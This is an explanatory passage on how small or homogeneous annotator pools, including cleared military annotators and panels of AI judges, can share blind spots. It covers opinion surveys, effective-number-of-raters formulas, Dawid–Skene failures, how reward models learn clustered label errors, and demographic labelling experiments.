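Several officers also contacted the researchers to object, mistakenly, that sending troops into such a crisis would be illegal under the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878. The act has large exceptions, and the scenarios were written to fall within them. The researchers had noticed from contact with military students that training often blurs what the law forbids with what the profession discourages. A handful of messages is too few to show how common the belief was, but if these officers were checking a model's answers about the law, they could all mark the same correct answer as wrong.

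Other surveys give a more mixed picture of how soldiers and civilians differ. Zwald and Berejikian (2022), in *Is There a Public–Military Gap in the United States?*, compared 470 serving officers with a representative sample of the public to test the political scientist Samuel Huntington's contrast between a liberal society and a conservative "military mind". They confirmed parts of it but also found important differences that it does not predict.

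People with military experience also disagree among themselves. Travis Endicott surveyed 200 veterans and 999 civilians and found that veterans with more combat experience held less hawkish views, according to PsyPost's *The more combat experiences that veterans endure the less hawkish*. A pool of former infantry soldiers might therefore judge a proposed air strike differently from a pool of veterans who did office work. Views also differed by party when Bell, Gift and Monten (2022) surveyed trainee army officers in 12 training battalions for *The moral foundations of restraint*. Those who leaned Democratic generally gave more weight to protecting civilians when it conflicted with military advantage or the safety of their own troops, and military training did not fully remove the difference.

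It is also unclear why officers are cautious about using force. *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone Than Statesmen?* describes the common view that combat experience makes soldiers reluctant to recommend force, but it also raises the possibility that they are cautious because civilian leaders can punish them for a failed operation. If fear of punishment is the reason, their caution might not carry over to annotation, because they would not risk losing a command over a label.

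### How much of the gap is demographic

Military officers are one kind of elite, the term political scientists use for politicians, civil servants and others with influence over policy. Joshua Kertzer's 2022 meta-analysis pooled experiments that tested both elites and ordinary people. In such experiments, researchers change one detail of a question, such as who is making a threat, and measure how much the answers change. Kertzer compared that change between the two groups for 162 of these details, called treatments. The groups differed by a statistically significant amount for 39 treatments, and for only 19 (11.7%) after a correction for the number of comparisons.

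Kertzer also compared opinions directly, using 1,504 matched foreign-policy questions from surveys of 5,741 foreign-policy leaders and 20,479 members of the public between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. A correlation of 1 would mean that their answers rose and fell together perfectly from question to question. After Kertzer adjusted for demographic characteristics, the correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. This suggests that much of the apparent gap comes from demographic differences between elites and the public, and comparatively little from being an elite.

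Guntermann and Lenz (2022) rechecked the work in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*. The finding about experiments held, but they thought it might reveal less than it seemed to, because few of the treatments had moved anyone. If a treatment affects neither group, the groups will look alike whatever they think. After they removed unsuitable comparisons and combined similar ones, 23% of the differences between elites and the public were significant. Only 28 treatments had a significant effect on the public, and elites reacted differently to 43% of those.

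The 43% may be too high, because selecting results that were significant in one group tends to favour cases where chance exaggerated that group's reaction, and therefore its difference from the other group. Many of the elite samples were also small. The true share of treatments to which elites and the public react differently could be well above 12% and well below 43%.

Guntermann and Lenz found stronger evidence that elite and public opinions are similar. Among people who had received no treatment, elite and public answers had a correlation of 0.87, without adjusting for demographics. But a high correlation can hide a constant difference. If cleared annotators rated every conversation one point more dangerous than outsiders did on a ten-point scale, the correlation would be 1. A classifier that blocked everything above a fixed score would still block more conversations if it were trained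 on the cleared group's ratings.

Even if Kertzer's explanation is right, a restricted pool with an unusual demographic make-up would still hold unusual opinions. But the remedy depends on the cause. An agency could recruit more widely or give more weight to the labels of underrepresented groups if demographics cause the gap, but this would help little if the profession causes it, because a more diverse group of officers would give much the same answers.

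The Naval War College survey suggests that profession can matter a lot. Most military officers are men with degrees, and among the voters, men with degrees were even more in favour of sending in the army than everyone else. Adjusting for sex and education would therefore have widened the gap between officers and voters. Kertzer's result is an average over many questions, and a professional norm would most likely affect answers to a question about the army's own role.

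### From opinions to labels

The surveys suggest that some groups resembling cleared annotators hold different opinions on some subjects. They do not show that these groups would produce different labels, because the respondents did not label anything. Someone's views about sending troops to a riot are unlikely to affect whether they recognise a bomber in a clear photograph, but could easily affect which of two answers they prefer when a model advises a governor about the riot.

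If the designers' guidelines call for a model to set out the legal options without recommending one, an officer who follows them will keep the profession's norm out of the label. But if the designers ask only for the better answer, most officers might choose the one that advises against using the army. A reward model would then learn to favour advice that two thirds of voters in the survey rejected.

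## Why a small or similar group can agree and be wrong: the statistics

Even without a direct test of cleared annotators, statistics can show two ways a restricted pool might go wrong. It may have so few members that their personal quirks don't average out, or its members may be so alike that they make the same mistakes. More labels from the same people will not fix either problem. Adding people helps when the pool is too small, but if it is too uniform, it needs people who differ from its current members.

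### Too few people, or people too alike

Suppose raters score conversations for danger on a ten-point scale. The score that rater $j$ gives to conversation $i$ is the sum of four parts:

$$y_{ij} = q_i + b + s_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $q_i$ is the score the conversation deserves, and $b$ is a bias the whole pool shares. The term $s_j$ is the rater's personal standard, since some people are a little strict on everything and others a little lenient. The term $e_{ij}$ is a one-off slip, such as misreading a line.

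Call the standard deviation of the personal standards $\tau$ and that of the slips $\sigma$. If $k$ raters all score the same $n$ conversations, the pool's average score is wrong by $b$ plus a random amount with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma^2}{nk}}$$

Labelling more conversations shrinks only the second term, which comes from the slips. Once $n$ is large, the standard error is about $\tau/\sqrt{k}$. With $\tau = 0.5$ and four raters, that is 0.25 points. Labelling still more conversations would barely reduce it, because the same four people would apply the same four standards to each one. Increasing the number of raters to sixteen would halve the error.

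The shared bias $b$ does not appear under the root sign, so adding raters from the same pool does not reduce it. The table shows the typical error (root mean square, in points) when $\tau = 0.5$ and the number of conversations is very large.

| Raters | No shared bias | Shared bias of 0.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Differences in raters' personal standards are also easier to notice than a shared bias. These differences make raters disagree with each other, so the organisers can estimate $\tau$ from the labels and work out how many raters they need. A shared bias causes no disagreement, so the organisers cannot detect it from the pool's own labels.

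### The effective number of raters

Most pools fall in between, with members who share some of their errors. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of sources with shared errors provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. That smaller number is the effective number of raters.

Take $J$ raters whose errors all have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and suppose the errors of any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their average error is the sum of $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances, divided by $J^2$:

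$$\frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{J}\,\big[1+(J-1)\rho\big]$$

For $J^*$ independent raters, the variance would be $\sigma^2/J^*$. Setting the two equal gives

$$J^* = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

Twelve raters with an error correlation of 0.3 are therefore worth about 2.8 independent raters. As $J$ grows, $J^*$ approaches $1/\rho$, so even an entire profession with that correlation would be worth no more than 3.3. The first four raters provide most of the benefit, as they are worth 2.1.

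In this formula, $\rho$ is the correlation between raters' errors, not the agreement between their labels. Two perfect raters agree on everything and share no errors. Calculating $\rho$ requires correct answers from outside the pool. Records of expert judgment sometimes make this possible, but many recent measurements come from panels of AI judges because they can label thousands of items cheaply.

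In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Over 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time. It would have been right about 94% of the time if they had erred independently, allowing for some items being harder than others. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

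Mixing models from different companies may help only a little. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data for online shops, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. If people are similar, hiring annotators from a second agency would add some independence, but annotators from the two agencies would still tend to share some errors. Kohli also estimated that human panels are about twice as independent as AI ones, but that estimate came from drawing answers at random from the pooled responses of 100 people, which removes any habits that particular people share.

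A shared bias adds a further term. The average squared error of the panel is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{J}\,\big[1+(J-1)\rho\big]$$

Averaging reduces the second term toward $\rho\sigma^2$ but does not change $b^2$. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, split the error of a panel of 32 models similarly. They measured how closely the panel's mix of answers matched people's on three language tasks. The panel did about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 people chosen at random. Even an unlimited number of similar models would have done only as well as 2.4 to 4.0 people.

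Whether a mistake counts as bias or correlation depends on the set of images. If annotators mistake every decoy bomber for a real one, the error is pure bias in a set containing only decoys. In a set of all aircraft images, it appears as correlation because the annotators are all wrong on the same few pictures and mostly right on the rest.

### Five raters with a blind spot

The effect is easiest to see with yes-or-no labels. Take five raters who are each right 80% of the time and whose errors are independent. Their majority is right when at least three of them are right, which has a probability of

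$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + 5(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 = 0.942$$

Any two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$.

Now give all five a blind spot: they are always wrong on the same 10% of items. To keep their overall accuracy at 80%, they must be right on 88.9% of the rest. Any two of them now agree on all of the blind spot and on about 80% of everything else:

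$$0.1 + 0.9\,(0.889^2 + 0.111^2) = 0.822$$

Their majority is wrong on every item in the blind spot and right on 98.8% of the others, so its accuracy is $0.9 \times 0.988 = 89.0\%$.

| | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each rater | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement between two raters | 68% | 82% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Items on which all five agree | 33% | 60% |
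| Unanimous labels that are wrong | 0.1% | 17% |

A manager who judged these panels by inter-rater agreement would pick the worse one, even after correcting for chance. If the two labels are equally common, two raters who guess will agree half the time, and the usual correction gives the independent panel a score of 0.36 and the panel with the blind spot 0.64. Hiring more raters of the same kind would bring the accuracy of the independent panel's majority vote close to 100%, while the other panel's could never exceed 90%.

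Reviewing disagreements is a common safeguard, and the OSReward benchmark relied on it. Suppose a perfect reviewer corrects every item on which the five raters are split. If the raters' errors were independent, about three labels in 10,000 would still be wrong. With the blind spot, about 1,000 would be, because the raters would agree on those items and the reviewer would never see them. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels made by people and AI judges, allows for this by treating agreement as a sign that the label may be right or that the judges may share a bias.

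### Where shared errors come from

Experts make similar mistakes largely because they look at the same evidence. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model an expert's opinion as a weighted average of cues, such as test results or reports, plus random noise. The correlation between two experts' opinions then depends on five things: how many cues there are, how strongly the cues correlate with each other, how unequally an expert weights them, how similar the two experts' weights are, and how noisy their judgments are. Over most of the range the researchers examined, the correlation between the cues mattered most.

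Their formula gives surprisingly high correlations even between the opinions of experts who think differently. Suppose two analysts read the same eight reports, and any two reports have a correlation of 0.5. Each analyst ranks the reports by importance and weights them by rank, but the two rankings are unrelated. With a modest amount of noise (a ninth of the variance of a noise-free opinion), the analysts' opinions still have a correlation of 0.87. Even if the reports were uncorrelated, the figure would be 0.71, because both analysts would still be averaging the same eight reports.

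Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 fantasy-baseball enthusiasts, who estimated the value of unnamed players from a few statistics. They split the participants into four groups and gave the groups different sets of statistics. The model correctly ranked the groups from most to least correlated, and its predicted correlations were off by no more than 0.08. The result is encouraging, but the sample was small and the researchers controlled all the information, whereas real experts also use their own knowledge.

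These are correlations between opinions, and some of the correlation arises because good cues lead everyone to the truth. The same cues can also mislead everyone. If a report wrongly says that a country has retired a type of missile launcher, every annotator who trusts it will tend to mislabel that launcher as something else. Asking them to work separately would not help, because the error came from the report. Shared training works through the weights, by teaching everyone to look at the same feature first.

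Working conditions are another possible cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that long exposure to distressing material could shift what raters prefer, for example towards answers that offer immediate comfort. Raters with the same employer, schedule and material might then shift together. As an illustration, they divide 1,000 raters into groups of 200 and assume a correlation of 0.1 within each group. By the formula above, each group is then equivalent to about 9.6 independent raters, and the whole workforce to about 48.

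They also distinguish this loss of precision from the bias itself. If strained raters produce 20% of the labels, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the share of comforting choices across the whole dataset rises by three percentage points, whether or not the raters' errors correlate. The idea is still a hypothesis, because most of the evidence on strain comes from content moderators and nobody has measured its effect on preference labels. It seems most relevant to people who review images of child abuse or war casualties, where the restricted pool is small and everyone sees the same kind of material.

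### How Dawid–Skene can penalise the annotator who is right

Developers often try to improve on a majority vote by giving more weight to reliable annotators. The best-known way to do this without gold labels is the method Dawid and Skene introduced in the late 1970s, which estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together. A common version starts with the majority label for each item and scores every annotator against those labels. It then re-estimates the labels, giving more weight to annotators who scored well, and repeats both steps until the results stabilise.

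*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that the method assumes annotators' answers are independent once the true label is fixed. Agreement is good evidence of skill under that assumption, which a restricted pool can easily violate.

Suppose five annotators label 1,000 images of aircraft, 100 of which show decoys. On the 900 real aircraft, all five are right 95% of the time, with independent errors. Four call every decoy real. The fifth once worked with decoys and spots them all. Her true accuracy is 95.5%, and each colleague's is 85.5%. But the majority is wrong about every decoy, so a method that scores annotators against the majority would rate her about 85.5% accurate and each colleague about 95.5%.

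The simplest version of the method weights each vote by the logarithm of the odds that the annotator is right. Her colleagues each get a weight of about 3.1 and she gets about 1.8, and further rounds don't change the ranking. An employer who renewed contracts based on these scores would let go of the one person who could have corrected the dataset.

Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, found this reversal among 13 AI agents that answered 160 exam questions. Six were versions of one weak model and answered 43% to 49% of the questions correctly. Four were versions of a stronger model and scored 76% to 83%. Dawid–Skene's answer matched the weak six's most common answer on 98.8% of the questions. Its accuracy was 50%, compared with 62.4% for a plain majority vote, and its ranking of the agents was roughly the opposite of their true accuracy (rank correlation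 −0.62). On simulated agents with independent errors, the same program was more accurate than the majority vote, so the shared errors caused the failure.

An obvious correction is to count a group of similar annotators as roughly one vote. This raised accuracy to about 71.6%. But when Berti-Equille tried thousands of other combinations of agents on four sets of questions, the correction usually helped only if the largest group was weaker than the rest. If the largest group was the strongest, the correction discarded good votes and generally lowered accuracy. Neither of the two statistics she tested could reliably distinguish these cases without the correct answers.

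This result is awkward for a restricted pool because its members may agree either because they share a blind spot or because they know something outsiders don't, and the right way to treat their votes depends on which is true. Knowing the answers to a few questions would help a great deal. With 20 labelled questions, picking the best agent gave 80.5% accuracy, higher than any of the voting methods.

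### How a reward model picks up shared errors

A reward model learns shared errors more readily than random ones because training fits it to the features of an output that predict the label. If annotators mislabel 20 of 100 similar conversations at random, the model can still learn the right judgment from the other 80. If they mislabel all 100 because they misunderstand a piece of slang, the model learns to associate that slang with the wrong label.

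Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, showed that clustered labelling errors do more damage than scattered ones in networks that recognise handwritten digits. When they changed 20% of the training labels at random, accuracy stayed close to 100%. When they changed the same number in clusters of similar images, accuracy fell to about 80%. They found that a network tends to give a new image the most common label among the training images that resemble it. Clustered errors become the most common label among similar images, which scattered errors rarely do. An annotator sorting pictures of cats and dogs would produce clustered errors, in their example, by marking every poodle as a cat.

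Whether errors are consistent also matters when many labels are wrong. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, trained classifiers on small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy was 85.4% when half the labels were wrong at random, but 40.7% when half were wrong consistently, with mislabelled images from each class always given the label of the same neighbouring class.

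At low error rates, though, Peng and Jin found that consistent errors did almost no damage. With 9% of labels wrong, accuracy stayed at about 94%. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) explains this by showing that networks can tolerate even structured errors if the correct label remains the most common one, even by a small margin. In Peng and Jin's experiment, the wrong labels were scattered across each class, so every kind of cat still had mostly correct labels. By contrast, a blind spot may cover only 1% of the data, but the correct label hardly ever appears there.

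Not every consistent error does harm. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) compared the errors in a real image search with the same number of shuffled errors. Networks fitted the real errors faster, but those errors reduced accuracy on test images less. Many of the real errors were irrelevant pictures. A search for "Mouser", meant to find cats, mostly returned toy guns and the products of an electronics distributor. Learning to call a toy gun a cat does not make a network worse at recognising cats. Annotators' mistakes matter when users later give the model the kind of item the annotators mislabelled.

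Uniform strictness can be harmless too. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that reward models trained on graded comparisons barely changed when the researchers shifted all the ratings in the same direction, but lost accuracy as random errors increased. This makes sense for a model that ranks answers, because taking a point off every answer does not change their ranking. The same reasoning does not apply to a classifier with a fixed cut-off.

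Once a reward model has learned an error, the next stage of training can magnify it. Take the three-point shift from the example of strained raters, and suppose it moves the preference for comforting answers from 50% to 53%. Standard reward models turn preferences into differences between scores by taking the logarithm of the odds. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that the comforting answer gains a score advantage of

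$$\Delta r = \ln\frac{0.53}{0.47} \approx 0.12$$

During the next stage, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ limits how far the main model moves from its starting point. At the theoretical optimum, the odds of the favoured answer rise by a factor of $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, for example, the factor is about 3.3, so a tilt too small to notice in the labels could more than triple the odds of one kind of answer. Real training stops short of the optimum, and the reward model may not fit the shift exactly, so the effect could be smaller.

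*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives some idea of how many labels must be wrong before the effect is measurable. It reports training a small language model on 800 preference pairs, with 0%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels wrong in a consistent way. At 20% or more, the model's preference for the better answer became clearly weaker. A separate comparison found no measurable difference in accuracy between datasets with about 25% and 20% wrong labels. Average scores like these could still hide a large effect on one narrow topic.

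### Why a test from the same pool misses the problem

If the five raters with the blind spot label the test set as well as the training data, a model that copies their majority verdict on every item scores 100%, although it is right only 89.0% of the time. A model that is always right scores 89.0%, so a developer who trusted the test would release the less accurate model.

Real models don't copy a panel perfectly, because they can't predict its random errors. A model that learned the panel's blind spot and got everything else right would score about 99% on the panel's test, but its true accuracy would be 90%. Each rater, scored against the panel's majority, would also appear to be right about 90% of the time, when the true figure is 80%.

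Speech recognition tests can reward mistakes. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) examined the transcripts that developers use to score their systems. In 745 recordings from one popular test, a panel of independent models unanimously flagged 1,113 places where the transcript seemed to contradict the audio. Where the transcript is wrong, a system scores higher for reproducing the mistake than for writing down what the speaker said.

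How much this distorts a score has to be measured case by case. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a language model wrote both the classifier's training labels and its test labels. An independent labeller disagreed with the test labels on 37 items, but only about 15 of the classifier's 140 errors fell on those items, so doubtful test labels explained little of its error rate. This check works only if the second labeller is unlikely to share the first labeller's mistakes. A retired analyst from the same agency would probably agree with the pool about decoys, and so would not reveal the pool's errors there.

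The same problem affects attempts to measure $\rho$. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, randomly corrupting 10% of the gold labels raised the estimated error correlation among AI judges only from 0.206 to 0.226. Mistakes that the gold labels share with the raters are much worse, because the shared errors then count as correct answers and the estimate comes out too low. A held-out annotator test, which uses labels from people who supplied none of the training data, avoids this to the extent that those people do not share the pool's blind spots.

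### Where the formulas break down

The formula for the effective number of raters assumes that every pair has the same error correlation, but a real pool may contain clusters. Suppose ten annotators come from two schools, five from each, with an error correlation of 0.6 within a school and none between schools. Together they are equivalent to 2.9 independent raters. An eleventh annotator from either school would add about 0.01 to that number, while one from a third school would add about 0.5, even if that person were no more accurate than the others.

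Broomell and Budescu trace a related result to Hogarth, who found that a group gains more from adding an expert who lowers its average correlation than from adding the most accurate one available. A rule that admits only the highest scorers on an entry test could therefore produce a weaker panel than a rule that also admits a few people with a different background.

Clemen and Winkler also paid special attention to errors that follow a bell curve, and their formula can be misleading for yes-or-no labels. The five raters with the blind spot have an error correlation of 0.44, which makes them worth 1.8 independent raters. Yet their majority is right 89.0% of the time, almost as often as the majority of three independent raters who are each 80% accurate (89.6%). Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Li and colleagues had the same difficulty with their 32 AI judges, who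 were worth about 2, about 2 to 4, or about 4 to 6.5 independent judges, depending on the measure. An effective number is therefore hard to interpret unless its author explains what it is supposed to match.

All of this depends on each item having a correct answer. When annotators have authority in Coyne's sense, there may be no correct answer, and the effective number then has to measure something else, such as how closely the pool's mix of answers matches the public's.

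Finally, a pool of experts with correlated errors can still be the best one available. If twelve experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, and twelve laypeople make independent errors that are typically twice as large, the laypeople's average is slightly more accurate than the experts'. But laypeople share misconceptions too. If their errors also have a correlation of 0.3, the average of any number of laypeople is less accurate than one expert working alone.

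## Experiments that change who labels the data

Some researchers have given the same items to different groups of annotators and compared the labels. A few have also trained a model on each group's labels and compared the models. None of the experiments described here used cleared annotators. Most recruited crowdworkers to judge whether a comment was offensive or a chatbot's answer was harmful, and then grouped the workers by race, gender, age or politics.

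### The same comments, different raters

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) had three pools of American crowdworkers rate 25,500 comments from news sites. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the control pool was neither. The researchers picked two thirds of the comments for mentioning African Americans or LGBTQ people. Five people from each pool rated each comment, which produced 382,500 sets of ratings.

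On average, the pools barely differed. The LGBTQ pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 4.5% higher than the control pool's. If the control raters called 20% of comments toxic, the LGBTQ raters would call about 20.7% toxic. African American raters did not differ significantly from the control pool on toxicity, although their odds of seeing a threat were 40% higher.

Differences on individual comments cancel out in these averages. On about 12% of comments, each specialised pool's mean rating was at least one point higher or lower than the control pool's on a four-point scale. On some comments, the control raters and the African American raters were each unanimous but gave opposite labels. One commenter remarked sarcastically that a suspect was not "brown enough" to be called a terrorist, which every control rater and no African American rater marked as toxic. The reverse happened when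 another commenter complained that a news story had not mentioned that the killer was black and the victims were white.

Those two comments come from the 100 with the largest gaps. Chance probably explains some of the 12%, because a mean of five ratings is imprecise. If ratings of the same comment typically vary by a point, more than a tenth of comments would show a gap that large even between two pools recruited in the same way. Comments with a large gap mentioned identity more often than comments with no gap (71% against about 49%). That fits a real difference between the pools, but raters in any pool may disagree more about comments that mention identity.

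Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2024), in *GRASP*, deal with this problem by comparing agreement inside a group with agreement across its boundary:

$$\text{group association index} = \frac{\text{agreement among the group's members}}{\text{agreement between members and everyone else}}$$

An index of 1 means that a group's members agree with each other no more than they agree with outsiders. To see how far chance could move the index, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the raters' demographic details and recalculated it.

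The first dataset contained 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, all rated by the same 104 Americans. White men had an index of 1.26, the only one in this dataset that stayed significant after a correction for the number of tests. Asian women had an index of 0.54, so they agreed with each other less than with everyone else. Age and gender made no significant difference on their own. Region mattered more in the second dataset, in which 4,309 people from 21 countries had judged whether social media posts were offensive. The index was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa and 1.31 for North America.

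Even members of the more cohesive groups often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, white men scored 0.218 among themselves and 0.173 with everyone else. Internal agreement across all the groups ranged from about 0.03 to 0.24. Knowing that a rater is a white man therefore helps little in predicting how he will rate a particular conversation. The index can also be high when agreement is low both within the group and with outsiders. Its highest value, 2.2, was for people over 50 in China and culturally related countries, whose internal agreement was only 0.137.

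An agency could calculate this index for cleared and uncleared annotators who labelled the same proxy items. A high value would show that the cleared group shared something outsiders lacked, which could be knowledge or a mistake.

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, by Pei and Jurgens, covers a wider range of labelling tasks. Its dataset, POPQUORN, contains 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people recruited to match the US population by sex, age and race. For one task, 262 of them rated how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were on a five-point scale. Black raters scored the same comments 0.29 points higher than white raters did, and people aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25. Men and women did not differ significantly. Overall agreement was 0.29, so here too individuals differed a great deal.

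In another POPQUORN task, which is closer to factual labelling, 459 people read passages and highlighted the answers to questions. Pei and Jurgens scored each answer by its overlap with the official one. On a 100-point scale, people with graduate degrees scored six points higher than people who had finished only high school, and those aged 50 to 54 scored nearly 12 points higher than the youngest group. Background can therefore correlate with accuracy as well as taste, though the survey could not establish the cause. The researchers also checked 50 imperfect answers by hand and found eight cases where the crowd was right and the official answer was wrong.

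Pei and Jurgens also tried to work out who had originally labelled the Reddit comments. White raters' scores correlated at 0.66 with the original labels, compared with about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters, so Pei and Jurgens suggested that the original annotators were more likely to be white. This inference is shaky. A representative US sample contains far fewer Black and Asian people than white people, so the average scores of Black and Asian raters rest on fewer ratings and would correlate less well with almost anything. A reliable way to infer a pool's make-up from its labels would be useful to outsiders studying secret pools.

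### Models trained on one group's labels

Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier on each pool's labels, and the ranking of the three classifiers depended on the test. They scored each classifier by how often it would rank a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. On HateCheck, a public test for hate-speech detectors, the classifier trained on LGBTQ raters' labels scored highest, at 0.792, compared with 0.746 for the control pool and 0.709 for the African American pool. On news comments labelled by ordinary crowdworkers, it scored lowest, at 0.869, compared with 0.903 and 0.914.

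In *Whose Preferences?*, Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) found no tendency for models to be best at predicting the group whose labels they were trained on. They showed 1,000 people pairs of similar comments about different groups, such as two religions, and asked whether it would be unfair to delete one comment but keep the other. They then combined the answers with an older dataset and trained classifiers on the labels of one group at a time. The classifier trained on people under 38 predicted their labels with 60.5% accuracy and older people's with 62.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Classifiers trained on Democrats and on Republicans were equally good at predicting Republicans. The choice of group still affected the models, which differed significantly by gender, race and age on a common test.

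One reason may be that these classifiers learned people's guesses about what the average American would think, rather than their own opinions. The older dataset consisted mostly of such guesses, so the researchers trained on guesses throughout. The new survey asked for both, and the guesses differed between groups at least as clearly as the opinions did. Race and LGBTQ identity, for example, had a significant effect on the guesses but not on the opinions.

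This matters when annotators are meant to apply the designers' judgment. Telling people to apply someone else's standard instead of their own does not make their labels interchangeable, because they may disagree about what that standard is. A written guideline with worked examples should leave less room for disagreement than the phrase "average American".

### What a change of raters did to language models

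In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the one missing for cleared annotators. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and each rated five chatbot answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. The odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher for Black participants than for white participants, and 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals.

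The researchers then tuned seven small language models on one group's feedback at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups being compared. They used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model to make higher-rated answers more likely, without needing a reward model. Models tuned on liberals' feedback scored 5.0 points higher out of 100 for emotional awareness than models tuned on conservatives' feedback. The gap between models tuned on white and Black participants' feedback was 4.7 points. Models tuned on women's feedback scored 3.4 points lower for toxicity than models tuned on men's. (In the detailed results, the three gaps are 4.9, 4.6 and 3.5.) Each difference appeared only in the quality being rated. For instance, women's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness.

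GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned the scores, so they measure how well the trained models met GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness or politeness. They don't establish that liberals, white people and women give better feedback. Conservative and Black participants were more likely to call the original answers emotionally aware, and if they had graded the final models, they might have seen no shortfall in the ones trained on their own ratings.

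Two human experts checked the judge on 50 answers and agreed with it 85% of the time. That is reassuring about gross errors, but the check is too small to show whether the judge is biased towards one group's idea of emotional awareness, because the gap in question is about five answers in a hundred.

The effect sizes may not hold for other models either. Ali and colleagues describe the effects as consistent across the seven models, but they report pooled estimates in the paper and put the results for each model in an online repository. A pooled gap of five points could come from seven similar gaps, or from large gaps in some models and almost none in others. All seven were also versions with their safety training removed or left out, so there was a lot of toxicity to reduce. A commercial model that already produces little toxic text would probably change less. Two of the seven also scored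 no better than guessing on a test of general knowledge.

The most striking result was that tuning on every individual rating cut toxicity about 53% more than tuning on the majority label. The table shows the change from the untuned models on a scale from 0 to 1. The label counts are approximate and were calculated from the paper's description of its data.

| How the researchers combined ratings | Labels left | Change in toxicity |
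|---|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Took the majority rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Took one rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous answers | About 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a safety signal that majority voting discards, but the table supports a narrower reading. Keeping every rating left three times as many labels as majority voting, so part of its advantage could come from more data. Averaging is the fairer comparison with majority voting because it also leaves one label per answer, and it did about as well as keeping every rating.

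Majority voting probably did badly because there was often no majority. About three people rated each answer, choosing from five options. If all three chose differently, the researchers broke the tie at random, which amounts to picking one rater. That would explain why majority voting scored only slightly better than picking one rater for every answer.

A developer with few raters and a fine-grained rating scale has good reason to average the ratings. The case for averaging is weaker when a restricted pool gives yes-or-no labels, because three raters always produce a majority. Averaging also cannot correct a blind spot that the raters share.

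The researchers also did not score the tuned models on helpfulness, although participants had rated it. A developer would care about helpfulness as well as toxicity, because a model can become less toxic by giving blander or emptier answers.

### Writing examples and judging them

Researchers worried about small groups of annotators before training on human preferences became common. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets in which crowdworkers had written the examples themselves, such as science questions with right and wrong answers. A few people had written most of each dataset. One person had written 24% of the 5,457 questions in OpenBookQA.

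The researchers trained a language model on most of the writers and tested it on questions by writers it had not seen. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for each of the five groups of unseen writers was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random selection of the same size. The 23-point drop may be imprecise because that group had written only about 44 questions, so the drop amounts to about ten of them. Results on the other two datasets were mixed, with drops of up to 10 and 5 points for some groups and gains for others.

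Geva and colleagues tested whether the model did worse on unseen writers only because their questions were harder. They moved 10% to 30% of a prolific writer's examples into the training set and removed other examples to keep its size the same. Accuracy on that writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in the two smaller datasets. Training on a few more examples should have made little difference if the questions were just hard, so the model had not learned the writer's habits of phrasing before. In the third dataset, which had over 400,000 examples from 380 people, the change was marginal.

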